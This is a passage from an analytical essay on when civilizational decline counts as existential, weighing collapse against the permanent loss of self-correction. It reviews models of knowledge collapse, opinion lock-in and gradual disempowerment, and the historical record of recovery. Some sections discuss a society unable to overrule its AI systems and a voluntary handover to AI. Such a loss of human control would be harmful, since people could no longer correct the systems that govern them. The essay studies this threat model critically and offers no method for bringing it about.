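- The goals of the parts must be compatible with the goals of the whole.

Humanity's control is its collective capacity to set and reset the goals that determine its future. People can lose this capacity without any AI gaining it, for instance if automated systems disrupt the institutions through which people make decisions.

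Losses of this kind are common, and many are temporary. A deadlocked parliament and a patient in a coma cannot set goals, but both may recover. Chin and colleagues point out that AI far below superintelligence can already cause some loss of control. If a test counted every such loss, many temporary or limited losses would qualify as existential catastrophes.

Sienicki and Sienicki count disempowerment as permanent only if people lose both their influence and every realistic means of regaining it. Dependence on machines or a temporary loss of control is not enough. The paper represents people's present influence as a number between 0 and 1, and treats the probability that they will keep or regain influence as a separate quantity. People could therefore have very little influence now and still have a good chance of regaining it.

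This is more lenient than Popper's condition. For most of recorded history, most people lived under rulers they could not vote out, yet those societies changed through revolts, wars and the deaths of kings. If a violent uprising still has a realistic chance of success, people have not permanently lost the ability to correct their society, although using it would cause terrible suffering.

The paper acknowledges that the number for present influence does not measure how that influence is divided among people. If one person commanded all the machines, a human would still be directing civilization, but Popper would not accept this as self-correction. The test makes little sense for concentrated power unless it measures whether people in general can change course.

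We might also ask whether humanity ever had a capacity for self-correction. Chin and colleagues note that humanity has no central authority, explicit objectives or designed control loop. It has mostly corrected itself through its parts, as when one country tries something and others copy or avoid it. A commenter on the blog A Thousand Nations doubted its claim that democracy is very good at removing bad leaders, because people may not know their government is bad until they see a better one elsewhere. Humanity could therefore keep much of its capacity while many countries lost theirs, as long as some stayed different. It would be in more danger if every country adopted the same arrangement.

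Collapse and disempowerment can also occur together, and either could lead to extinction, the third endpoint. If the chance of avoiding each endpoint is 90% and the three are independent, the chance of avoiding them all is 73%. Sienicki and Sienicki warn against assuming independence because the endpoints may share causes. Without that assumption, the chance of avoiding all three could be anywhere from 70% to 90%.

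### Four imaginary societies

Four cases help to separate the tests. In each of them, suppose that the condition is worldwide.

| Society | Unrecoverable collapse? | Permanent loss of self-correction? |
|---|---|---|
| Prosperous, but unable to overrule its AI systems | No | Yes |
| Ruined, with people free to rebuild | No, if they have the means to rebuild | No |
| Living under a good arrangement that nobody can change | No | Yes |
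| Able to correct itself, but choosing not to | No | No |

### Prosperous, but unable to overrule its AI systems

Sienicki and Sienicki observe that an organization may have the legal authority and physical access to switch a system off but still find this very hard because it has no workable alternative. They ask whether people can reverse the delegation in practice. People are still able to replace the systems if doing so would take twenty years and a tenth of everyone's income, however much they would dislike it, but they are unable to if cities would starve before any substitute was ready and nobody could prepare one beforehand.

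The self-correction test also depends on which decisions people can no longer overrule. Chin and colleagues compare control to herding, in which a shepherd moves the flock without commanding each sheep. People could lose all say over electricity prices and hospital schedules and still decide what kind of society they want. The test should therefore apply to the highest-level goals, or it will again count too many losses of control as existential catastrophes.

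A society could become much better at dampening disturbances while its people entirely lose the ability to judge whether their rulers and policies are any good. Kasirzadeh's discussion of self-correction concerns the first ability, as when a shortage of prey limits the number of predators. This society may be excellent at that, and a defender could say it corrects itself better than ours does, because its systems might spot failing bridges, dangerous drugs and bank runs long before any human official would. Popper and Deutsch had the second ability in mind. A thermostat has only the first, since it can keep a room at a set temperature but someone else has to decide how warm the room should be.

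The systems might also change their goals whenever people objected. People would then have influence for as long as the systems kept responding, like the subjects of a benevolent dictator. Popper rejected this arrangement even for human rulers, because it would still take responsibility away from everyone else.

The collapse test does not count this case as an existential catastrophe. Even someone who cares only about comfort should hesitate to accept that result, because everyone's comfort in this case depends on systems whose goals nobody can correct.

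### Ruined, with people free to rebuild

Suppose war has destroyed the cities and killed most people, and the survivors live in scattered farming towns with elected councils. If they can rebuild, neither test counts this as an existential catastrophe, which seems right. They are less able to correct mistakes than people were before the war, because towns on different continents can no longer talk to each other. But each town can still govern itself, which gives the survivors a starting point for recovery.

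If one detail changes, so that the survivors are just as free but have permanently lost the means to rebuild, the outcome is an existential catastrophe on the collapse test. It isn't one on the self-correction test, because the survivors can still notice problems, agree on them and change course. The self-correction test is too narrow here, since the survivors have nothing much better to change to.

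Chin and colleagues' definition of control has the same gap. Goals only have to be plausibly attainable, and what is attainable depends on circumstances. Sending a person to the Moon was unattainable for most of history. People who can reach only small goals, and set themselves only small goals, are in control under this definition even if they have permanently lost the ability to achieve more.

The collapse test can also count too many outcomes as catastrophes. If the farming towns were happy and just, and lasted for a million years without regaining industry or science, the capacities that sustain today's civilization would be gone for good, but some people would think that humanity had finally got things right. Sienicki and Sienicki partly avoid this problem by defining recovery as regaining what a "viable" human future needs, which doesn't have to include today's technology. But people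 who disagree about the towns will also disagree about what counts as viable, so the test still depends on a value judgment.

### A good arrangement that nobody can change

Suppose governments build a world order that ends war and torture and really is good, but design it so that nobody, including themselves, can ever alter it. The self-correction test counts this as an existential catastrophe because people have permanently lost the ability to change course, so the test seems too broad.

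A fallibilist would reply that nobody can ever know that the arrangement is good. In Nautilus, Deutsch says that all past claims of infallibility were "built on sand" and led to intellectual or political tyranny. If the most powerful governments of 1750 had made their idea of a good society permanent, we would probably still have slavery.

The reply is persuasive but not decisive, because a society that can correct its mistakes can also make new ones, such as bringing back torture. Suppose the best possible future is worth 1, and the permanent order has an 80% chance of being worth 0.9 and a 20% chance of hiding a flaw that leaves it worth 0.05. Its expected value is 0.73. A society that can still change its policies does better only if its expected value, after all its improvements and blunders, is higher than that. Deutsch is optimistic that it would be, but fallibilism alone doesn't show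 that he is right, since it also implies that people will sometimes replace good policies with bad ones.

A permanent rule about a single issue is at most a partial loss of control. An unbreakable ban on slavery, for example, would remove one option but leave people free to change almost everything else.

Popper held that no majority, however large, should be entitled to give up the rule of law that allows people to dismiss their government. A crude self-correction test would count even this permanent restriction as a loss, so a sensible version has to exempt permanent rules that keep other mistakes correctable. Deutsch adds that institutions should themselves be open to criticism. The two positions are compatible if people may improve the method of removing governments but may not abolish it.

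### A society that could correct itself and chooses not to

If people have thought carefully about their situation and are content with it, it is hard to see it as a catastrophe. But the claim that they could change course often turns out to be false.

Each country might be willing to change course if the others did, but unwilling to go first. Humanity as a whole would then lack the capacity for self-correction, even if every country had it, because self-correction at that scale requires countries to agree.

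People's goals may also have drifted. Chin and colleagues describe someone who watches extreme content online, gradually develops different goals, and quits a job to join an extremist group. If AI influences what people want, they might decline to change their society for reasons they would once have rejected. They would still have the power to act, but they would be worse at noticing that anything is wrong.

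Or people may no longer know whom to blame. Popper thought this happens under proportional representation, where coalition partners share responsibility and voters get used to the idea that no party is really accountable. He was arguing for two-party systems, but one can accept the mechanism while doubting that argument. If every party followed the same AI advice, voters could still be able to dismiss the government but see little point in doing so.

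If people really could fix a dreadful situation and know it, but never will, nearly all of the future's value may be lost. Neither test counts this case, so both undercount catastrophes. Greaves's objection to measuring potential by the best available policy applies again, because what people could do matters less than what they are likely to do. The expected-value definition handles the case better, but it requires outsiders to judge that a free people has chosen badly, when it may only have chosen something the outsiders dislike.

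A society might also choose to give up its capacity for self-correction. Chin and colleagues discuss "AI successionists", who are open to AI replacing humanity, and a short-lived attempt to found a religion around an AI godhead. If a majority voted for an irrevocable handover to AI, the society could correct itself until the handover but not afterwards, so the self-correction test would date the catastrophe to the handover, however popular the decision was. Chin and colleagues suggest that humanity should change its largest goals slowly, so that people have time to check whether the new ones are better.

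### Whether the loss is itself the catastrophe

The self-correction test has two interpretations. Losing the capacity for self-correction might itself make a future catastrophic, or it might be a sign that the future has lost most of its expected value.

The best argument for the first view begins with Deutsch, who asks, in a quotation collected by Quotewise, whether the duty not to destroy the means of correcting mistakes could be the only moral imperative, with all other moral truths following from it. Anyone who calls a locked-in future good is relying on beliefs about value that may be wrong. While people can still change course, someone may discover the error and persuade the rest, but after that every remaining mistake is permanent, including mistakes about what is valuable. Destroying the means of correction is therefore worse than any ordinary mistake, and no estimate of how good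 the future will be can justify it, because the estimate could be one of those mistakes.

The best argument for the second view compares two worlds that have equally lost the capacity for self-correction. In one, the machines in charge are kind, and in the other they are cruel. If the loss is itself the catastrophe, both worlds have suffered the same catastrophe, but nobody choosing between them would be indifferent. Deutsch's question is also easier to answer on this view, because the means of correcting mistakes matter only if mistakes make the world worse in some other way.

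If losing the capacity for self-correction is only a sign of catastrophe, how bad the loss is depends on what people are stuck with. Suppose the future is worth 1 if people can still change course, 0.9 if they are stuck with something good, and 0.05 if they are stuck with something bad. The expected loss exceeds half of the future's value when the chance of something good is below about 53%, and exceeds 90% only when that chance is below about 6%. For a world order that people had designed and tested for a century, the chance might be well above 53%. There is less reason to expect that of an arrangement that nobody chose and that emerged from competition between firms and states.

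The second view seems more plausible to me as a general account, or at least it explains more of the cases.

This view accounts for the difference between the kind world and the cruel one, and for the free survivors who can never rebuild. Popper's point about responsibility still counts, because if directing their own affairs is valuable for people, even the kind world has lost something permanently.

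## Mathematical models of decline and recovery

Whichever criterion we use, calling a decline existential requires some reason to think that people could not recover from it. Mathematical models can supply one. A modeler specifies how a society loses and regains capacity, then works out whether it can end up stuck. The result is only as reliable as the assumptions. Some modelers assume irreversibility outright, while others derive it from assumptions about more ordinary things, such as how hard people study.

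### A race between recovery and closure

Suppose a society has declined. In any year it may begin a lasting recovery, at rate λ, or the way back may close for good, at rate μ, for instance because the last people who know some essential job die without successors. Whichever happens first settles the matter. If both rates are constant, the chance that neither has happened after t years is e^(−(λ+μ)t). Adding up the chance of recovery over all future years gives

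P(recovery) = ∫ λe^(−(λ+μ)t) dt = λ/(λ+μ).

Let λ be 1/200 a year, so that recovery would take 200 years on average if it remained possible. The chance of recovery is 83% if μ is 1/1000 a year but only 20% if μ is 1/50 a year, even though the society is equally good at rebuilding in both cases.

Only the ratio of the two rates affects the outcome, so slow recovery is not dangerous in itself. In the earlier example, where a future without recovery is worth 0.05, the decline is existential at α = 0.5 if closure is more than about 1.1 times as likely as recovery in any given year. At α = 0.9, closure has to be more than 18 times as likely. The decline of a society with a 20% chance of recovery is therefore existential at α = 0.5 but not at α = 0.9.

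The sum of the rates determines how long it takes, on average, for a society to either recover or lose the ability to. This takes 167 years in the first case and 40 in the second, and the average is the same for both outcomes. When recovery soon becomes impossible, four out of five societies never recover, and the rest do so in about 40 years on average. A historian who looked only at the recoveries could easily conclude that this kind of decline was mild.

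Repeated declines are much more dangerous than a single one. A society with an 83% chance of recovering from each decline has a 40% chance of recovering from five in a row, assuming that no decline affects the next. If each decline doubled the closure rate for the next, perhaps by using up resources needed for recovery, the chance would be about 3%.

Irreversibility is an assumption here, since μ is defined as the rate at which recovery becomes impossible. We need a model of the capacity itself to see how recovery might become impossible.

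### When removing the pressure is not enough

Let C be a society's capacity to do something valuable, such as running its own courts or training its own engineers, and suppose that

dC/dt = rC²/(1+C²) − dC.

The last term is decay, which shrinks capacity by a fraction d each year as people retire and forget. The first term is rebuilding, which levels off at r when capacity is high and is very weak when capacity is low. A dozen engineers can do much more to train successors if they work in one college than if they are scattered across a country.

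Capacity stops changing when the two terms are equal. One such state is C = 0. The others satisfy C² − (r/d)C + 1 = 0, so

C = [r/d ± √((r/d)² − 4)]/2.

At r/d = 2.5, the nonzero steady states are 2 and 0.5. The states at 0 and 2 are stable, and 0.5 is the threshold between them. Capacity returns to 2 if it is above 0.5 and falls to 0 if it is below.

If d rises because machines do the work and fewer people practice it, r/d can fall below 2. The equation then has no positive solution, and capacity falls towards 0 from any starting point. If d later returns to its old value, the state at 2 exists again, but the society stays near 0, an effect called hysteresis. Capacity would then recover if an outside push, such as a large number of foreign teachers, lifted it above 0.5.

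For a time, ending the pressure is enough to allow recovery. If r is 0.10 a year and d rises from 0.04 to 0.06, capacity takes about 107 years to fall from 2 to the threshold of 0.5. The society can recover without outside help only if d returns to 0.04 within that time. Shortly before the threshold, capacity is falling at less than a quarter of its initial speed, so the decline might seem to be leveling off when little time remains to stop it.

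A sudden shock can also push capacity below the threshold. The loss that a society can survive shrinks as r/d approaches 2:

| r/d | Healthy state | Threshold | Largest loss the society can survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 75% |
| 2.2 | 1.56 | 0.64 | 59% |
| 2.05 | 1.25 | 0.80 | 36% |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | none |

Kasirzadeh's accumulative pathway has the same pattern. In the third row, capacity has fallen by less than 40%, but the margin of safety has halved.

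As with the tax office, whether the loss is irreversible depends on what help is available. Suppose capacity has fallen to 0.1. Returning d to 0.04 would not allow recovery, but cutting it to just under 0.01 would, because the threshold would then be below 0.1. A society that cannot recover by undoing the original change may therefore still recover by cutting d much further. It may also recover easily with help from neighbors, but humanity as a whole has none.

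The threshold depends on the square in the rebuilding term. If rebuilding were rC/(1+C) instead, any remaining capacity, however small, would grow back as long as r was greater than d. In practice, then, recovery depends on whether a small remnant can still rebuild faster than it decays.

### AI and the stock of shared knowledge

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) derives a trap of this kind from the choices of individual learners. In the model, a good decision requires both general and specific knowledge. A doctor, for example, needs to know how diseases work and what is particular to the patient. Specific knowledge is useless without general knowledge. Learning takes effort and produces both, but learners are rewarded only for the specific knowledge, while the general knowledge goes to everyone who comes later.

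AI in the model gives accurate advice about the specific case. People then have less reason to learn, so they add less to general knowledge, which also goes out of date as the world changes. In simplified notation, with X for the precision of general knowledge,

1/X(next generation) = 1/(X + gIe) + s.

Here e is the effort each person chooses, I is the size of the group that shares its knowledge, g is the general knowledge produced per unit of effort, and s is the rate at which knowledge goes out of date. People make more effort when X is high and less when AI advice is accurate.

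A trap exists when the elasticity of effort, which measures how strongly people respond when learning becomes less rewarding, is above 4. When knowledge is already scarce and halves again, the effort needed to maintain it falls to a quarter of its previous level. With an elasticity of 3, actual effort falls only to about 35%, which is more than enough for knowledge to recover. With an elasticity of 5, it falls to about 18%, and knowledge keeps declining.

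In this model, if the elasticity is below 4, more accurate AI still reduces general knowledge, and extremely accurate AI reduces it to almost nothing. But even a near-total loss is reversible, because any remaining knowledge grows back once people have a reason to learn again.

If the elasticity is above 4, general knowledge can have two stable levels, one high and one at zero, separated by a threshold. More accurate AI raises the threshold. Past a certain accuracy, the high level disappears and knowledge falls to zero from any starting point, as capacity did in the worked example when r/d fell below 2.

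Acemoglu and colleagues also describe a policy for recovery. A government could suppress AI advice completely until knowledge had recovered, then allow it again with a permanent limit on its accuracy. This works only if knowledge is still above the threshold that would apply without any AI. Below that, even a total ban fails. Sharing knowledge more widely lowers this threshold, so it might still allow a society to recover when a ban could not.

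The best permanent limit on AI accuracy may be close to the level at which knowledge collapses completely. As the group that shares knowledge becomes very large, the accuracy that maximizes welfare approaches a fixed fraction of that level. The fraction is more than 80% for any elasticity above 4. A regulator aiming for the best outcome would therefore need a fairly good estimate of the collapse point, which nobody has.

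The paper therefore derives irreversibility, but only under a demanding condition. With an elasticity of 4, people cut their effort by about 34% when the reward for an extra hour of learning falls by 10%. Acemoglu and colleagues present the work as pure theory and do not estimate the elasticity, though they expect it to be lower where institutions impose a minimum, as medical schools do. The critical value is higher still if people can partly separate specific from general learning. It becomes 8 if general knowledge grows only with the square root of effort.

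*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) criticizes the model for depending on this unmeasured number. It also cites a 25% decline in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. The decline fits the claim that people contribute less when AI can help them privately. However, contributions would fall whether the elasticity was 2 or 6, so the decline doesn't show whether the loss would be reversible.

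Another of its objections is that AI can produce general knowledge too. Acemoglu and colleagues accept this for fields where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics, and they add a steady flow of AI-produced knowledge in an extension of their model. The worst outcome is then a low level of general knowledge instead of zero. More accurate AI advice still lowers that level, and Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary of the research, concludes that public knowledge will erode unless AI's own contributions are very strong. AI may contribute that much in mathematics but far less in fields such as local government.

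Robbins objects in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that each generation in the model lives for a single period, with no older people to teach the young. Robbins argues that including older people would change the results about stability. It might, since a grandparent who learned before AI arrived still has general knowledge to pass on. But if each new generation learned less than the one before, grandparents would only delay the collapse.

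### False beliefs that reinforce themselves

People can also lose the ability to notice mistakes by becoming confident in something false. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) models a group of people and one language model that all estimate the same unknown quantity. Everyone collects new evidence each round. The language model also learns from people's beliefs, and people learn from its answers. People mistakenly treat those answers as independent evidence, when they partly repeat people's own earlier opinions.

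Let N − 1 be the number of people, a the weight that the language model gives each person's belief, and b the weight that each person gives the language model's. A weight of 1 means taking the other's stated confidence at face value. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group ends up with a false belief if

(N − 1)ab > 1.

The left side is the factor by which confidence grows when opinions make a round trip through the language model. If it is above 1, confidence in recycled opinions grows exponentially, while real evidence accumulates at a steady rate and so has less and less influence. In simulations with the factor at 0.9, groups converged on the truth, and at 1.1 every group settled on a wrong answer. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough to push the factor above 1. With millions of users, the factor may not exceed 1, because people tend to give each opinion less weight when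 it comes from a larger crowd.

Lock-in also follows here, provided that trust stays high. An extension allows trust to change, but only slowly, and the factor never falls to 1. Nothing in the equations makes people trust the language model less when their own evidence keeps contradicting it.

If they did lose trust, they could recover quickly. Everyone in the model forms a new belief each round from their own evidence and the latest reports, so two rounds in which everybody ignored the language model would remove the old error. In the first round people would return to their own evidence, and in the second the language model would learn from their corrected beliefs. The loop could then start again, but from better evidence. This recovery is possible because everyone in the model has a private source of evidence that AI cannot influence, which may not be true of people who also get their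 facts from AI.

Qiu and colleagues ran a second simulation in words instead of numbers. A small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played 100 people and an authority whose opinions came from the group. The people had opinions on four topics from an online debating forum. On all four, the group converged near one end of the scale. The instructions probably contributed to this, because they described the authority as an expert, told the simulated people to take an unambiguous stance, and gave them no new evidence.

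The usage data come from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 users and ChatGPT models over about a year. Qiu and colleagues measured the variety of concepts in users' messages, focusing on those related to morality, politics and religion. The variety of these concepts fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users.

Qiu and colleagues also looked at three dates when the website switched to a newer version of a model, which had presumably learned from more recent human text. On their main measure, the trend in variety turned downwards at all three. When they followed individual heavy users and controlled for other influences, all six versions of the analysis showed a decline, but it was statistically significant in only two. They describe the evidence as preliminary.

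Even a clear decline in variety would be weak evidence of lock-in. The data show which concepts people raised with a chatbot, not what they believed. The data also can't show whether variety would have returned if the chatbot had been removed.

### Sahoo's irreversibility threshold

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) models how governments that focus on visible crises neglect slower problems, hand more decisions to AI, and lose the people who could question it. Unlike the other models, it includes a timeline, in which human capacity to contest AI decisions reaches an "irreversibility threshold" after 15 to 20 years. Standard safeguards, such as formal channels for challenging AI decisions, delay this to between 25 and 35 years but do not prevent it.

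The main equation is

C(next year) = C × (1 − δD − a),

where D is the share of decisions that people have delegated to AI. Sahoo sets δ at 0.08 and a at 0.09, and a applies only in years when people leave their capacity unused.

Both terms in the equation are losses, so capacity can never rise. A government that took back every decision and put all its remaining experts to work would keep those experts but never gain another. Every loss is therefore permanent from the first year, with or without a threshold. Sahoo says that a society with high initial capacity can hold its position, but in this equation it can do so only by delegating nothing and using all of its capacity every year.

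The paper gives no value for the threshold and does not derive it. Sahoo argues that below some level, rebuilding human expertise would cost too much to compete with AI for funding. This could be true, but the equations include neither the cost of rebuilding nor the available funding.

We can estimate the threshold from the dates. If people delegate everything from the start and leave their capacity idle, between 6% and 2% of it remains after 15 to 20 years. If they delegate everything but somehow keep their capacity in use, between 29% and 19% remains. The threshold could be at any of these levels, or higher if delegation is partial. In the first case, capacity falls to a half in under 4 years, a tenth in about 12, and a hundredth in about 25, so the date of irreversibility depends heavily on where Sahoo sets the threshold.

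Sahoo tests the result by varying the two loss rates. The model reaches the threshold after 8 to 12 years with fast losses and after 40 to 50 years with slow ones, and Sahoo concludes that the threshold's existence does not depend on the parameters. But capacity that shrinks by some percentage every year will eventually fall below any positive level, so varying the loss rates could only change when that happens.

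One chart also conflicts with the equation. It shows capacity recovering under the most ambitious reforms, which include protected budgets and mandatory human deliberation. The equation can't produce a recovery for any values of δ, D and a between 0 and 1, so the recovery must come from something the paper doesn't specify.

The evidence for the loss rates is weak. For one of them, the appendix cites an article titled *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory* as the source for skill losses of 10% to 20% a month. Those losses would compound to between 72% and 93% a year, but the appendix gives an annual rate of 8% to 12%.

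Sahoo also offers a historical test, reporting that inflation-adjusted U.S. federal spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024 and never recovered from the financial crisis. But Sahoo describes these sums as about 86% and 52% of all federal spending, which would make the whole budget roughly $175 billion when it was several trillion. Even if the trend is right, it doesn't show that Congress couldn't have restored the money.

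Adding a single term for rebuilding changes the conclusion. If a society rebuilds 5% of its missing capacity each year while suffering the full losses of 17% a year, capacity settles at about 23% of its original level instead of zero, and it recovers fully once the losses stop. To show that a society could stay trapped at low capacity, Sahoo would have to show that rebuilding becomes disproportionately weak when capacity is low, as it does in the hysteresis model because of the squared term. The verbal argument about funding might be a reason to expect this, but the simulation adds no support for it.

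### Repeated collapses and rebuildings

Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026), in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, assume instead that recovery always follows collapse. They simulate ten possible futures over 1,000 years. In the model, a civilization consumes its resources until they run out or a random disaster strikes. It then loses part of its technology, lies dormant for some decades, and starts again with a fraction of its original resources. They chose most of the model's values to fit the story of each future, and they say that the values for collapse and recovery do not come from observation.

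In their results, even guaranteed recoveries can be brief and partial. In a future called Living with the Land, the first period of activity lasts 240 years. After that, each dormant century is followed by only about 24 active years, because resources return to just a tenth of their original level. Civilization is active for about 38% of the millennium and recovers six times, but by the end its technology peaks at less than a fifth of its starting level. Across the ten futures, the outcome depends most on what fraction of resources returns after a collapse and how fast civilization uses them up.

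Cooper, who objected to any sharp line between recoverable and unrecoverable states, has built models without one. *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe* treats history as a Markov chain, a set of states with a fixed probability of moving from each to the others. The states include preindustrial society, industrial society, a "time of perils" in which people have weapons that can destroy civilization, and settlement of several planets. The chain ends in either extinction or an interstellar civilization, which Cooper treats as safe. A society can collapse and rebuild many times before reaching either end.

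In the simplest version, every civilization has the same prospects as its predecessors, but in the others, prospects can change with each rebuilding. In *Fruit-picking as an existential risk*, Cooper (writing as Arepo, 2025) argues that prospects will probably get worse, because each civilization uses up the resources that are easiest to reach. If they get much worse each time, humanity may be limited by the number of attempts it gets rather than the time it has. Speeding up a recovery would then help less than leaving coal, phosphorus and metals for later civilizations.

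The calculators in *two tools for rethinking existential risk* turn a user's guesses about each step into a chance of eventual success. These are the results for a fall to preindustrial technology, including a run with estimates from David Denkenberger, a researcher on surviving global disasters:

| Run | Chance of success now | Chance after the fall | Loss compared with extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
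| Simple calculator, Cooper's early estimate | 52% | 23% | 56% |
| Full calculator, pessimistic | 38% | 22% | 44% |
| Full calculator, Denkenberger | 62% | 45% | 27% |
| Full calculator, optimistic | 70% | 59% | 17% |

By Greaves's comparison with extinction, the fall is an existential catastrophe only in the first of the four runs at α = 0.5, and in none of them at α = 0.9. Cooper warns against taking any single output seriously because the inputs, of which the full calculator has around 65, are guesses.

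Cooper assumes irreversibility only for the two end states. Any other setback changes the odds of reaching each one. In one of his examples, civilization faces a 0.2% risk of disaster each year during the time of perils, and a depression delays its exit from that period by ten years, which adds about two percentage points to the risk of disaster. If a disaster would reduce the chance of eventual success by a fifth, the depression lowers the future's expected value by about 0.4%. Slow harm from AI could have a similar effect by making institutions less competent for a few decades, even if they later recovered completely.

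The calculators are less useful for gradual disempowerment. Cooper does not model advanced AI separately and represents a lasting dictatorship only as a slightly lower average chance of moving on to the next state. They would count a society that spread to other stars as a success even if it were ruled by machines that nobody could overrule.

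## The historical and archaeological record of recovery after collapse

Every model of decline needs a rate of recovery, which most modelers have had to guess. Historians and archaeologists can study real cases, because many societies have lost people, governments and skills, and some later regained them. This evidence bears mainly on the collapse criterion, because it covers collapse in roughly Tainter's sense (a large loss of social and political complexity) and includes no society that stayed rich while machines took over its decisions.

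### Population downturns over 30,000 years

Riris, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations*, compared 154 population downturns in 16 regions, from the Arctic to the tropics, over 30,000 years. There are no censuses for most of that time, so they used radiocarbon dates. Charcoal and bone contain a radioactive form of carbon that decays at a known rate, so laboratories can estimate a sample's age from how much is left. Larger populations leave behind more hearths, bones and timber. Adding up the probable ages of all the dated material from a region should therefore give a curve that rises and falls roughly with its population, though the curve also depends on where archaeologists have dug and what has survived in the ground.

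For each region, Riris and colleagues fitted an exponential growth curve and ran 1,000 simulations to see how far the dates could stray from it by chance. A downturn began when the observed curve fell below the expected range and ended when it returned to it. They then scored each downturn using the observed curve's height at the start (b), the lowest point (x) and the end (e).

resistance = 1 − 2|b − x| / (|b| + |b − x|)

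resilience = 2|b − x| / (|b − x| + |b − e|) − 1

For example, if the curve falls from 100 to 60 and is at 90 when the downturn ends, resistance is 0.43 and resilience is 0.6. A resistance of 1 means the population did not fall, and a resilience of 1 means it returned exactly to its old level.

The median downturn lasted 98 years, but the lengths varied widely:

| Length of downturn | Number | Share |
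|---|---|---|
| 50 years or less | 47 | 31% |
| Between 50 and 100 years | 30 | 19% |
| 100 to 500 years | 48 | 31% |
| More than 500 years | 29 | 19% |

These times run until the curve was back within the expected range, not until full recovery, and in 86% of cases the curve was still below its starting level at that point. The median resilience was 0.64, which means the population regained about 78% of what it had lost. Often another downturn began before the population had fully recovered. Only about a third of the downturns cut the curve by more than half, so most were much milder than a civilizational collapse.

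Riris and colleagues found that populations with more frequent downturns declined less and recovered more. Frequency accounted for about 46% of the variation in resistance and 29% of the variation in resilience. Farmers and herders had more downturns than most other groups, so food production may have made people more vulnerable at first but more resilient in the long run. The researchers speculate that downturns taught people about their landscape and strengthened their networks for sharing knowledge. If so, a society that has gone a long time without a downturn may be poorly prepared for its next crisis.

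I am cautious about this finding because of how the paper measures frequency. According to its methods section, a downturn's frequency is its place in the region's sequence divided by its own duration. A region's fifth downturn would have a frequency of 100 per thousand years if it lasted 50 years, but only 10 if it lasted 500. Short downturns therefore count as frequent almost by definition, and they are probably also shallower, since the population had less time to fall. The published figures fit this reading of the method. South Africa's Cape region had 17 downturns in 9,950 years, or 1.7 per thousand years, but its published median frequency is 2.41 on a logarithmic scale, which is about 11 per thousand years if the logarithms are natural and over 250 if they are base 10.

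Another problem is that the resilience score falls when a population grows past its old level, because it measures distance from that level in either direction. In the example, a population that ended at 110 would also score 0.6, and one that ended at 150 would score below zero. In central China, the Caribbean and Korea, 11 downturns had negative scores because the population had grown well past its old level. So these regions look unusually fragile in the statistics, although Riris and colleagues point out that their populations recovered faster than normal. Korea also had the lowest frequency of downturns, so some of the link between frequency and resilience may come from the scoring.

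Most populations regained much of what they lost, usually within a few centuries, and this finding holds whichever measure of frequency is used. But the dates can't show whether the later inhabitants descended from the earlier ones, how they governed themselves, or what they had forgotten.

### What recovered after the western Roman Empire

Whether the western Roman Empire counts as a case of recovery depends heavily on what we measure. *From Regions to the World* (Davies, 2024) describes how, by the early third century, most goods consumed in the empire, including everyday ones such as pottery and olive oil, came from a single system of production and trade. The western half of the empire broke up in the fifth century, after the countryside had been losing people for a long time.

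The city of Rome had about a million inhabitants at its height and did not pass that figure again until the 1930s. A capital's population is a poor guide to a whole region's, since people who leave the capital may live well elsewhere. The Roman state never recovered. Later rulers called themselves emperors, but none of them governed the old territory from one center. Builders largely lost the ability to make concrete and did not regain it until the 19th century, even though Roman concrete buildings such as the Pantheon were still standing.

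Culture did better after the western Roman Empire fell. Resilience's *Inspirational Collapses?* (2026), an essay whose writers say they are not historians, notes that the West lost much of its literacy and long-distance trade, but monasteries preserved knowledge and new hybrid cultures formed. Roman institutions disappeared from the West but survived in the eastern half of the empire, which kept its law, language and administrative memory for centuries, despite losing much of its territory in the 600s.

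After more than a thousand years, the West recovered as a complex society that could support science and industry, though in a very different form. Its old government never returned, but that kind of recovery is not relevant to an existential claim, because humanity's prospects do not depend on restoring any particular empire.

The capacity for self-correction may even have grown as complexity fell. *Resilience* suggests that people may have had an opportunity to reclaim power when the imperial system ended, though it acknowledges that this is speculative and based on limited evidence. A farmer who no longer had to pay for a distant army might have had more say in local affairs, or might have come under the control of a local warlord. We cannot determine which was more common from pottery and radiocarbon dates.

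### How long it takes to build a complex society

If a collapse destroyed civilization everywhere, people would have to rebuild what earlier societies had built for the first time. In *The Characteristic Time Scale of Cultural Evolution*, Wand and Hoyer (2022) estimated how long one part of that process, the rapid growth of social complexity, originally took. They used records from 23 parts of the world in Seshat, a large databank of past societies. They shifted the records in time until they overlapped, then fitted a single S-shaped curve to all of them. The period of rapid growth lasted roughly 2,500 years.

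*Is there a typical rate of cultural evolution?* (2024) found a similar curve using only the middle part of each record, where there were no major breaks. This restriction was meant to capture steady growth and exclude invasions and crises that ended civilizations. The estimate therefore describes how quickly complexity grew where it did grow. It does not measure how often societies regained lost complexity, or how much faster they could have done so with a library.

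Jehn (2024), in *How long until recovery after collapse?*, combines this figure with two others to estimate the whole journey from foraging to industry:

| Stage | Estimated time | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging to early farming | about 2,000 years, possibly 500 | population downturns and the spread of farming in the Near East |
| Early farming to a preindustrial state | about 2,500 years | Wand and Hoyer's curve |
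| Preindustrial to industrial society | about 500 years | the falling share of workers in farming since about 1500 |

The total is about 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. Jehn calls this a rough estimate, and the first stage is the weakest part. Jehn estimates its length from how long populations took to recover from downturns, which is a different process from adopting farming. Jehn also writes that most downturns lasted 100 to 500 years, but only 31% did.

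A larger problem is that the estimate assumes favorable conditions and leaves out the wait for each stage to begin. Modern humans have existed for around 200,000 years and went without farming for nearly all of that time. Jehn considers a return to preindustrial society likely within a few thousand years if the environment is still suitable, but is much less sure that industry would return.

A temporary decline lasting five thousand years would be appalling for everyone who lived through it, but it would not be an existential catastrophe. The existential risk from a collapse depends on how likely the survivors are to recover at all.

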